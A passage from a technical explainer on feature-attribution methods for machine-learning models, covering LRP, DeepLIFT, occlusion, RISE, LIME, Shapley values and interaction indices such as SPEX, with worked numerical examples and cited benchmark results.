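The epsilon rule deals with contributions that nearly cancel. If the second input were 2.9, the contributions would be 3 and −2.9, summing to 0.1, and the basic rule would turn a relevance of 1 into 30 and −29. The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε. When ε is 0.25, this reduces the scores to about 8.6 and −8.3, but some relevance is lost. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) lists exploding scores as a frequent limitation of gradient-based methods and argues that such methods generally cannot capture conflicts between features accurately.

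The gamma rule increases every positive weight by a fraction γ before dividing the relevance. The total stays the same, but negative contributions count for less. As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-weights rule, which ignores negative weights.

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and others published in 2017, offers a justification for such rules. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and looks for a nearby "root point" where that function is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion around the root point then divides the relevance among the inputs, so that each input gets its weight times its distance from the root point. To repeat this in lower layers, the method assumes that a hidden neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a constant.

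For the neuron above, the relevance is 3x₁ − x₂, which is zero at the root point (2/3, 2). The actual input differs from that point by 1/3 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so expanding around it gives (1, 0), as the positive-weights rule does. Expanding around (0, 0) gives (3, −2), as the basic rule does. Expanding around the closest root point, (0.7, 2.1), gives (0.9, 0.1). All three points have nonnegative coordinates, so ReLUs in the layer below could output any of them. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore shows what each rule assumes, but someone still has to choose the root point.

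Ancona and colleagues object that the method assumes there is no evidence against the class and so produces maps with only positive scores. In their experiments with handwritten digits, removing pixels with negative scores raised the output, so the inputs did contain such evidence.

Researchers are still developing the rules, including versions for transformers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) rewrites a trained ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights, so that contributions cannot cancel inside either one, and then applies LRP. On VGG-16, the resulting maps changed less than those of LRP with the gamma rule when the input changed slightly, and they located objects more reliably on a pointing test. But they did worse than random scores on both of the paper's pixel-flipping tests, which alter the highest-ranked pixels to measure how the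 output changes.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a reference, their term for the baseline. The method runs the network on both the reference and the actual input and records every neuron's activation each time. A neuron's difference, Δ, is its activation on the actual input minus its activation on the reference. The backward pass uses "multipliers", which are slopes over the whole difference instead of at a single point. For a nonlinearity with one input, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Multipliers combine from layer to layer as gradients do.

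In the saturated example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 at the reference to −1, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the function cancel, so x's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This matches the score from integrated gradients but takes only a single backward pass.

The Rescale rule is less convincing for min(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (2, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU receives 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and outputs 1. The multiplier is 1, so the contributions to the ReLU's output are also 2 and −1. The network subtracts this output from x₁, so the score is 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 0 − (−1) = 1 for x₂. The score for x₁ is 0 even though changing x₁ to 0 would reduce the network's output from 1 to 0.

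Shrikumar and colleagues' alternative, RevealCancel, handles the positive and negative inputs to each nonlinearity separately. It measures the effect of each when it arrives first and when it arrives second, and averages the two:

- The positive part, 2, raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 2 if it arrives first. If it arrives second, it raises the output from 0 to 1. The average is 1.5.
- The negative part, −1, has no effect if it arrives first, because the output is already 0. If it arrives second, it lowers the output from 2 to 1. The average is −0.5.

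The final scores are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for x₂.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the difference on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. They inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, and one of the network's tasks was to recognize sequences that contained both. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally gave a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, even though the label depended on it. RevealCancel never did, but it produced more noise when used throughout the network, because it can assign scores to weak signals that never reach a neuron's threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore preferred the Rescale rule for the convolutional layers.

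Shrikumar and colleagues also compared methods by erasing up to 20 percent of the pixels in a handwritten digit to make the network classify it as a different one. Erasing the pixels selected using RevealCancel was the most effective. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which they took as a sign that saturation is uncommon in networks trained on those digits.

### When the methods give the same answer

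Ancona and colleagues showed that two of these methods can be computed as gradient times input by changing only the factor used at each nonlinearity f. In the table, z is the nonlinearity's input and z₀ is the value of that input at the baseline.

| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Multiplied at the end by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x |
| LRP, epsilon rule | f(z)/z | x |
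| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z₀))/(z − z₀) | x − x′ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope: 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. LRP with the epsilon rule therefore reduces to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, provided that ε is negligible and the rule assigns biases their share of the relevance. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

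So LRP can suffer from saturation too. In the saturated example, the ReLU is off at x = 2, so this version of LRP assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and none to x. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, wrote that LRP deals with the problem.

DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches the epsilon rule if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity outputs 0 for an input of 0. In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients also gives the same scores, because scaling the input up from zero scales every activation by the same factor, so no unit switches on or off and the slope stays constant. The network for min(x₁, x₂) has no biases, and DeepLIFT, the epsilon rule, integrated gradients and gradient times input all give (0, 1). *Robust Explainability* omits these conditions when it states that DeepLIFT and gradient times input are equivalent, but the saturated example has biases,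 and there DeepLIFT gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

Other nonlinearities can cause the epsilon rule to fail. The sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input near zero, so at z = 0.01 the factor f(z)/z is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting scores were concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful. DeepLIFT's scores were close to those of integrated gradients in most of their experiments, but not for recurrent networks whose gates multiply one signal by another. The Rescale rule does not satisfy completeness for such products.

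### Do the axioms justify a method?

Because experiments could not separate faulty attributions from faulty models, Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, which allow a method to be rejected without any experiment. To show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, for example, they constructed two networks that always give the same output:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

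At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. The Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could produce either network by chance, and that the explanation should not depend on which one it produces. Their argument is persuasive if an attribution is meant to describe how the output depends on the input, but less so if it is meant to describe the computation inside the network, because the two networks compute their output differently.

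Satisfying the axioms is much weaker evidence for a method. Dividing F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the features would satisfy completeness, sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry preservation, but you couldn't tell from the scores which features mattered. Only the dummy axiom rules this method out. Wang and colleagues warn that the usual axioms may be necessary but not sufficient for a meaningful explanation.

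Completeness also doesn't determine how the prediction changes when only some features are removed. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5, but removing either one changes nothing. Ancona and colleagues proved that no method they studied can produce scores that match the effect of removing each possible subset of features, unless the model behaves linearly.

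The two sides also disagree about min(x₁, x₂). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, use the same function to compare it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. At (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective", but note that the Shapley value takes far more computation and requires running the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

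Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who did the most to justify integrated gradients rigorously, also doubt that there is a single best method. One of their proofs relies on an axiom called proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that this seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for features in a model.

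Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend integrated gradients with an example in which the output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With both features at 2 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes half to each feature. They find the equal split naive because x₁ enters the product 100 times and x₂ only once. But setting either feature to 0 would make the whole product 0, so an equal split is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to know which features were necessary for the output.

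## How do occlusion and LIME explain a model from its outputs alone?

Occlusion and LIME explain a model by running it on altered copies of the input and comparing the outputs. Unlike integrated gradients, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, they don't need access to a network's internals. They therefore work on models with no useful gradient, such as a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and on models that a company offers only as a service that takes inputs and returns scores. Sarpong and Commey group both methods with random masking, and treat the choice of altered copies as the assumption that defines each method.

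### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion covers a patch of the image, records how far the class score drops, and moves the patch along:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with patch i covered)

When Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square hid the face but not the ball, the network's top label became "tennis ball". A strong activation need not have a strong influence on the output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label most.

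Occlusion runs the model once for each position of the patch. When Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) compared masking methods in *RISE*, they used a square patch 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time over images 224 pixels wide. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs. Covering each pixel separately would take 50,176 runs.

A small patch may also leave so much of the object visible that the score hardly changes, while a large one locates the evidence only roughly. The colour of the patch matters too, because the model responds to whatever replaces the hidden part. For language models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a replacement by averaging over every token that could have appeared in the same place.

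Like any method that removes one feature at a time, occlusion can also miss features that substitute for each other. For F = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, both features score 0 because either one alone keeps the output at 1. Covering both with one patch would produce the full drop of 1, but they may be too far apart in the image for that. Testing every pair of the 441 patches would take 97,020 runs.

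### Random and learned masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, hides many parts at once. It multiplies the image by N random masks M₁, …, M_N and gives each pixel the average score over the masks that kept it:

aᵢ ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σₖ F(x ⊙ Mₖ) × Mₖ(i)

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average mask value. Masking every pixel independently would produce unnatural speckle and allow an enormous number of possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues instead switch each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount.

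In the max example, the output is 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is kept, so both get a score of 1. But a third feature that the model ignores gets 0.75, because at least one of x₁ and x₂ is kept in three cases out of four. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same map.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with two tests. Deletion blacks out pixels from the highest-ranked down and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, so lower is better. Insertion adds the pixels to a blurred image in the same order, so higher is better. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the results were:

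| Method | Model runs per image | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best, but it used eight times as many runs as LIME, and the deletion test darkens pixels much as RISE does. Some of RISE's maps were also noisy, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible ones.

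Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single informative mask instead. Let m(u) be 1 where the mask keeps pixel u and 0 where it deletes it, with values in between allowed. Their "deletion game" looks for the mask that minimizes

λ × Σᵤ (1 − m(u)) + F(x altered by m)

The first term penalizes deleting much of the image, and the second is the class score that remains after the deletion. The "preservation game" reverses the aim and minimizes λ × Σᵤ m(u) − F(x altered by m) to find a small region that is enough to keep the score high. Both searches follow the model's gradient, usually for 300 steps, so unlike occlusion and RISE, they can't work from outputs alone.

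For max(x₁, x₂), the deletion game removes both features if λ is below 0.5 and neither if it is above. If λ is below 1, the preservation game keeps one feature and drops the other, but the objective does not determine which.

The search can also lower the score without removing any evidence, because neural networks respond erratically to patterns that natural images don't contain. On a photograph of a cup, Fong and Vedaldi's first version drew fine swirls along the rim. On another image, it put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. To reduce these artifacts, they learned a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring values and shifted the image slightly during the search. As a result, the masks often miss very small objects.

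The penalty λ has no natural value, and different values produce different masks. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) fix the mask's area instead. They find the best smooth mask that keeps 5 percent of the image, then 10 percent, and so on up to 80, and report the smallest that scores at least as high as the whole image. In one example, about 15 percent of the image scored higher than the whole image, presumably because the rest lowered the class score.

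### LIME as an algorithm

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the results of the alterations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the input into units that a person can understand, such as words or "superpixels", which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which units are present.
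2. Make N altered copies by switching off random units, and run the model f on each copy z.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ gives distant copies almost no weight.
4. Fit a linear surrogate model, g(z′) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼz′ⱼ, with at most K nonzero coefficients wⱼ, by minimizing Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over the copies.
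5. Use the coefficients as the attributions.

Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected units by weighted least squares. In 2016, explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about ten minutes. KernelSHAP later used the same kind of regression with different weights.

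Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being favourable, and the units are the words "superb" and "excellent". The table lists four copies of the review, including the unchanged one, with an assumed weight for each.

| Copy | Model's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 |
| "Excellent" deleted | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| "Superb" deleted | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
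| Both deleted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The best-fitting surrogate is 0.43 + 0.3 × superb + 0.2 × excellent, so "superb" gets 0.3 and "excellent" gets 0.2. Occlusion would give them 0.2 and 0.1, because it never deletes both words together. If K were 1, LIME would keep only "superb", with a coefficient of 0.27, and a reader would not learn that "excellent" mattered.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured the benefit of deleting several words at once. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them on average. A method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where a single deletion often leaves the prediction unchanged.

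### What changes the coefficients

With a kernel so wide that all four copies count equally, the coefficients in the example rise to 0.45 and 0.35. With a very narrow kernel, they fall to 0.2 and 0.1, which are occlusion's scores. For max(x₁, x₂), narrowing the kernel in the same way moves both scores from 0.5 to 0.

The kernel width matters here because the words interact. If each word added a fixed amount to the output, the surrogate would match all four copies exactly at any width. Likewise, for linear models, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) found that the width had no effect on the size of the coefficients, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening the kernel changed little.

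The choice of units can matter even for a linear model. For tables, LIME divides each column into bins and treats "in the same bin as this input" as a unit. In an experiment in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, changing from four bins to five put every coefficient near zero. This can happen even with a single column. Suppose f(x) = x, the values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and LIME explains the prediction at x = 1. With four bins, the input falls in the bin from 0 to 5. The average output is 2.5 in that bin and −0.83 in the others, so the coefficient is 3.33. With five bins, the input falls in the bin from −2 to 2. The average output is 0 both in that bin and in the others, so the coefficient is 0.

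For images, the units depend on how the software segments the picture. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, changing only the segmentation. They report R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

| Units | Rank correlation between runs | R² | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
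| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Boxes around text, background as one unit | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

Quickshift and SLIC are standard algorithms designed for natural photographs. The grid is stable because its sixteen cells leave few coefficients to estimate, but cells that large locate the evidence only roughly. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with a grid and made the grid finer, the correlation fell steadily, to 0.62 for 30 by 10 cells.

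LIME runs with identical settings can differ because each draws new random copies. In the film review, a run that did not draw the copy with both words deleted would return 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.3 and 0.2. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data, using 1,000 copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. The Lasso makes this worse because a small change in the sample can determine which of two similar features it selects.

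The problem is less severe in some cases. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images with fixed superpixels. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement, averaged 0.89 for the ten strongest superpixels. This suggests that the top of the ranking was fairly stable, but the measure leaves out the weaker superpixels.

### Proposed remedies

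The simplest remedy is to use more copies, but each one requires a model run, and *BayLIME* (2020) notes that cutting the number of runs to save time makes the inconsistency worse. S-LIME calculates how many copies are enough. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up on a fresh sample. If the lead is 1 standard error and the test requires 1.645, S-LIME uses (1.645/1)², or about 2.7, times as many copies. The number of copies needs an upper limit, because the test might never separate two equally important features.

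*OptiLIME* (2020) reviews another proposal, which fits the surrogate to real training examples near the input instead of randomly altered copies of it. Repeated runs then agree, but the surrogate may be a poor approximation where training examples are scarce. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear surrogate with a tree, which can represent a rule such as "either word is enough", but this addresses poor fit more than variation between runs.

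*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures LIME's noise by rerunning it with different random seeds, then uses the resulting variation as a baseline for judging other differences between explanations. Anyone who uses LIME can do the same. If two applicants' explanations differ no more than explanations of the same applicant from two seeds, the difference needs no further interpretation.

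### What a good local fit establishes

A surrogate that fits well can predict the model's output for altered copies like those in its sample. In the film review, R² is 0.74. Narrowing the kernel brings it close to 1, because the surrogate can match the first three copies exactly once the fourth has almost no weight. But the fourth copy, with both words deleted, is the one that reveals their interaction, and the surrogate predicts 0.6 for it when the model's output is 0.1.

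A good fit also doesn't guarantee that the highest-ranked units matter most. In the document experiment, the segmentation with the best R² had by far the worst deletion score. Sampling is a further problem with tabular data. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME commonly samples each column independently, ignoring the links between columns, so the model may behave differently on the samples than on real data.

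A surrogate also can't describe a reason that its units can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is spread over the whole picture, so it remains visible elsewhere when any one superpixel is hidden, and no set of superpixel scores can identify it as the reason.

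## How do Shapley values divide a prediction, and what happens when features interact?

Occlusion measures what a feature adds when every other feature is present, but the feature may add a different amount when some of the others are missing. The Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over all these cases. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To apply it to a model, researchers treat the features as the players and the output as the winnings.

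### Averaging over every order of arrival

Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Suppose a model with two features outputs 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with the first alone, 0.3 with the second alone and 0.9 with both. If the features arrive one at a time, the amount each one adds depends on the order:

| Order of arrival | Added by feature 1 | Added by feature 2 |
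|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.7, which is the rise from 0.2 to 0.9, so they satisfy completeness.

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, meaning the amount it adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two.

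The formula takes v as given, so someone must first decide what the model receives in place of an absent feature. Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

The averaging follows from four axioms, which *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) states for models. Completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), dummy and linearity work much as they do for integrated gradients. Symmetry requires that two features get equal scores if they make the same marginal contribution to every set. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

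The example shows why. Its output is a sum of fixed amounts, each added when a particular group of features is present: 0.2 always, 0.3 with feature 1, 0.1 with feature 2, and a further 0.3 with both. Under the dummy axiom, features outside a group get none of its amount. Symmetry and completeness require the features inside the group to split that amount equally. By linearity, each feature's shares add up, so feature 1 gets 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 and feature 2 gets 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25.

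### Where the interaction goes

The last piece is the interaction between the two features, the part of the output that neither produces alone:

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3

Each feature receives half of the interaction effect, but the scores do not show this. A second model, with outputs of 0.2, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.9 for the same four cases, also has Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.25, although its features do not interact. Removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 0.6 in the first model and by 0.45 in the second.

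An interaction can also be negative, which happens when features duplicate each other. In the film review, "superb" alone raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, "excellent" alone raised it to 0.7, and both together raised it to 0.9. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.5. The two words split this equally, so each gets 0.25 less than it adds alone, which gives Shapley values of 0.45 for "superb" and 0.35 for "excellent".

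When three or more features interact as a group, Shapley values divide the effect of that interaction equally among them, so three features that act only together get a third each. If features interact only in pairs, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of each interaction that involves it. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP* (2022) uses a formula of this form to report main effects and interactions separately.

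### Estimating the values without running every subset

Computing exact Shapley values by running the model on every subset of n features takes 2ⁿ runs. That is about a million runs for 20 features. A 50-word text with each word as a feature would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or more than 35,000 years at a thousand runs per second.

Permutation sampling draws random feature orders and averages each feature's marginal contributions. Each order takes n + 1 model runs and gives one marginal contribution per feature. In the two-feature example, feature 1 adds either 0.3 or 0.6, so a single order misses the true value by 0.15. With 100 random orders, the typical error is 0.015. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many orders. Without interactions, every order gives the same answer, so one is enough. Consistent with this, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*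 (2016) reports that sampling works well for small or nearly linear models, but that on two decision trees it was much less accurate than regression.

That regression became KernelSHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values computed from a model's expected output. They also proved that a linear surrogate like LIME's has the Shapley values as its coefficients if a subset with k of the n features gets the weight

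(n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)]

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on those two. In the two-feature example, this fixes the constant at 0.2 and the sum of the coefficients at 0.7. Matching the model on the other two subsets would require coefficients of 0.3 and 0.1, whose sum is 0.3 too low. These subsets have equal weights, so least squares splits the shortfall equally and returns 0.45 and 0.25.

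LIME gives an altered copy of the input less weight the more features are removed from it, whereas KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so a copy that keeps only one feature gets the same weight as a copy that removes only one. With four features, each copy that keeps one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and each copy that keeps two gets 0.125.

Running the regression on every subset still takes time that grows as 2ⁿ + n³, so in practice KernelSHAP samples subsets, which introduces sampling error. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, repeating the estimates 200 times for each number of model evaluations. KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations, particularly when it used the Lasso. It fills in absent features by assuming that they are independent of the ones present.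 Replacing them with their averages takes even fewer evaluations, but also assumes that the model is linear.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and others introduced in 2018, avoids sampling subsets for decision trees and their ensembles. Because Shapley values are linear, it can handle each leaf of each tree separately and add up the results. Where a split uses an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. Suppose one leaf outputs 1 and all the others output 0, the input passes the two splits that lead to that leaf, and half of the training examples pass each split. Each split multiplies the output by 1 if its feature is present and by ½ if it is absent. The output is ¼ with neither feature, ½ with either and 1 with both, so each feature gets half of the 0.75 increase, or 0.375.

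The Shapley weights depend only on the size of a subset, so TreeSHAP needs just one running total for each size as it moves down the tree. A path with ten features has 1,024 subsets but only 11 sizes. The running time grows in proportion to the number of leaves and the square of the depth, so there is no need to sample. The remaining error comes from the training shares. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) explains that TreeSHAP uses those shares to estimate the expected output given the features that are present, without assuming that the features are independent.

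DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values for neural networks, using the average input as the reference. It computes exact Shapley values for small components, such as a single ReLU or max-pooling unit, converts them into multipliers and passes these back through the network. One backward pass takes far less time than thousands of model runs. But combining the components assumes that the network is linear and the features are independent, and the error can be large. For the network that computes min(x₁, x₂), DeepSHAP gives (0, 1), as the Rescale rule does, but the true Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), which RevealCancel also gives.

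### Scoring the interactions separately

Interaction indices report the 0.3 as a score of its own instead of dividing it between the features. In larger models, the interaction between features i and j can depend on the set T of other features present:

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The indices differ in how they combine these values and in how they treat interactions among larger groups. Suppose each index reports scores only for single features and pairs.

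The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player and averages δᵢⱼ over the sets of features that could arrive before it. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, scores a single feature by what it adds to the empty set. It scores a pair by averaging δᵢⱼ over random orders, where T is the set of features that arrive before either member of the pair. *Faith-Shap* (2022) fits a surrogate that has a term for every feature and every pair, using KernelSHAP's weights, and reports the coefficients.

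Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and others introduced in 2020, applies integrated gradients to the attributions that integrated gradients produces. It uses gradients instead of switching features on and off. The method requires second derivatives, but these are zero within the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network, so users must first replace the ReLU with a smooth substitute.

The differences show up in a model that outputs 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise. For Integrated Hessians, the model is the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0.

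| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

No pair of features affects this model's output without the third, so every pair score in the table comes from the three-way interaction. The Shapley interaction index's scores do not sum to the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues say this lack of completeness is why the index sometimes exaggerates interactions or gives them what looks like the wrong sign.

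The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies completeness and also has an axiom that keeps larger interactions out of the scores for smaller groups. Its single features therefore score 0, and the pairs, which are the largest groups it reports, receive everything else. Faith-Shap drops that axiom and instead uses the scores that make its surrogate fit the model best. It gives each single feature −1/6 because this improves the fit, even though no feature ever lowers the output. Over the six subsets with one or two features, the squared errors sum to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap is therefore better for predicting the model's output on partial inputs, while Shapley-Taylor is better for finding out what a feature does alone. Integrated Hessians gives the single features a third of the total between them, although none of them acts alone.

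### Finding interactions in long inputs

A text of 100 words contains about 79 million groups of up to five words, far too many to score one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) write in *SPEX* that earlier interaction methods could handle only up to about 20 features. Their method handles around 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features.

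SPEX represents the model's output with Fourier coefficients F(T), one for each group of features T:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

In the two-feature example, the coefficients are 0.475 for the empty group, −0.225 for feature 1, −0.125 for feature 2 and 0.075 for the pair. Multiplying the single-feature coefficients by −2 gives the Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.25, and multiplying the pair's by 4 gives the interaction, 0.3. For longer inputs, the Shapley value is

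φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|

where the sum covers only groups that contain i and have an odd number of members. A short list of large coefficients is therefore enough to estimate both Shapley values and interaction scores.

To find the large coefficients, SPEX hides words in chosen patterns and runs the model on each version. The patterns sort the coefficients into bins, and SPEX can measure only the sum in each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the patterns and runs the model again. Whether a shift flips a coefficient's sign depends on which words are in that coefficient's group, so the sequence of flips identifies the group. The small coefficients in the same bin act as noise, which SPEX corrects with an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to send messages over unreliable channels. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients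 it has found and searches the bins again.

The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the input, from 31,488 for 93 to 215 features to 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. Kang and colleagues tested the results on film reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment. They hid random sets of words and measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output, using R²:

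| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

A negative R² means that always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. Kang and colleagues do not find this surprising, because Shapley values only have to sum correctly for the whole review. The test also suits methods that, like SPEX, fit the model across all possible subsets. A random subset leaves out about half the words, nearly always between 170 and 230 for a 400-word review. The R² of 0.76 therefore applies to how DistilBERT treats reviews with about half their words missing, and is little evidence of how the model responds to small edits.

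SPEX's advantage over LIME was sometimes smaller on question answering. With the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SPEX scored 0.48 and LIME 0.43 on passages of 256 to 511 words.

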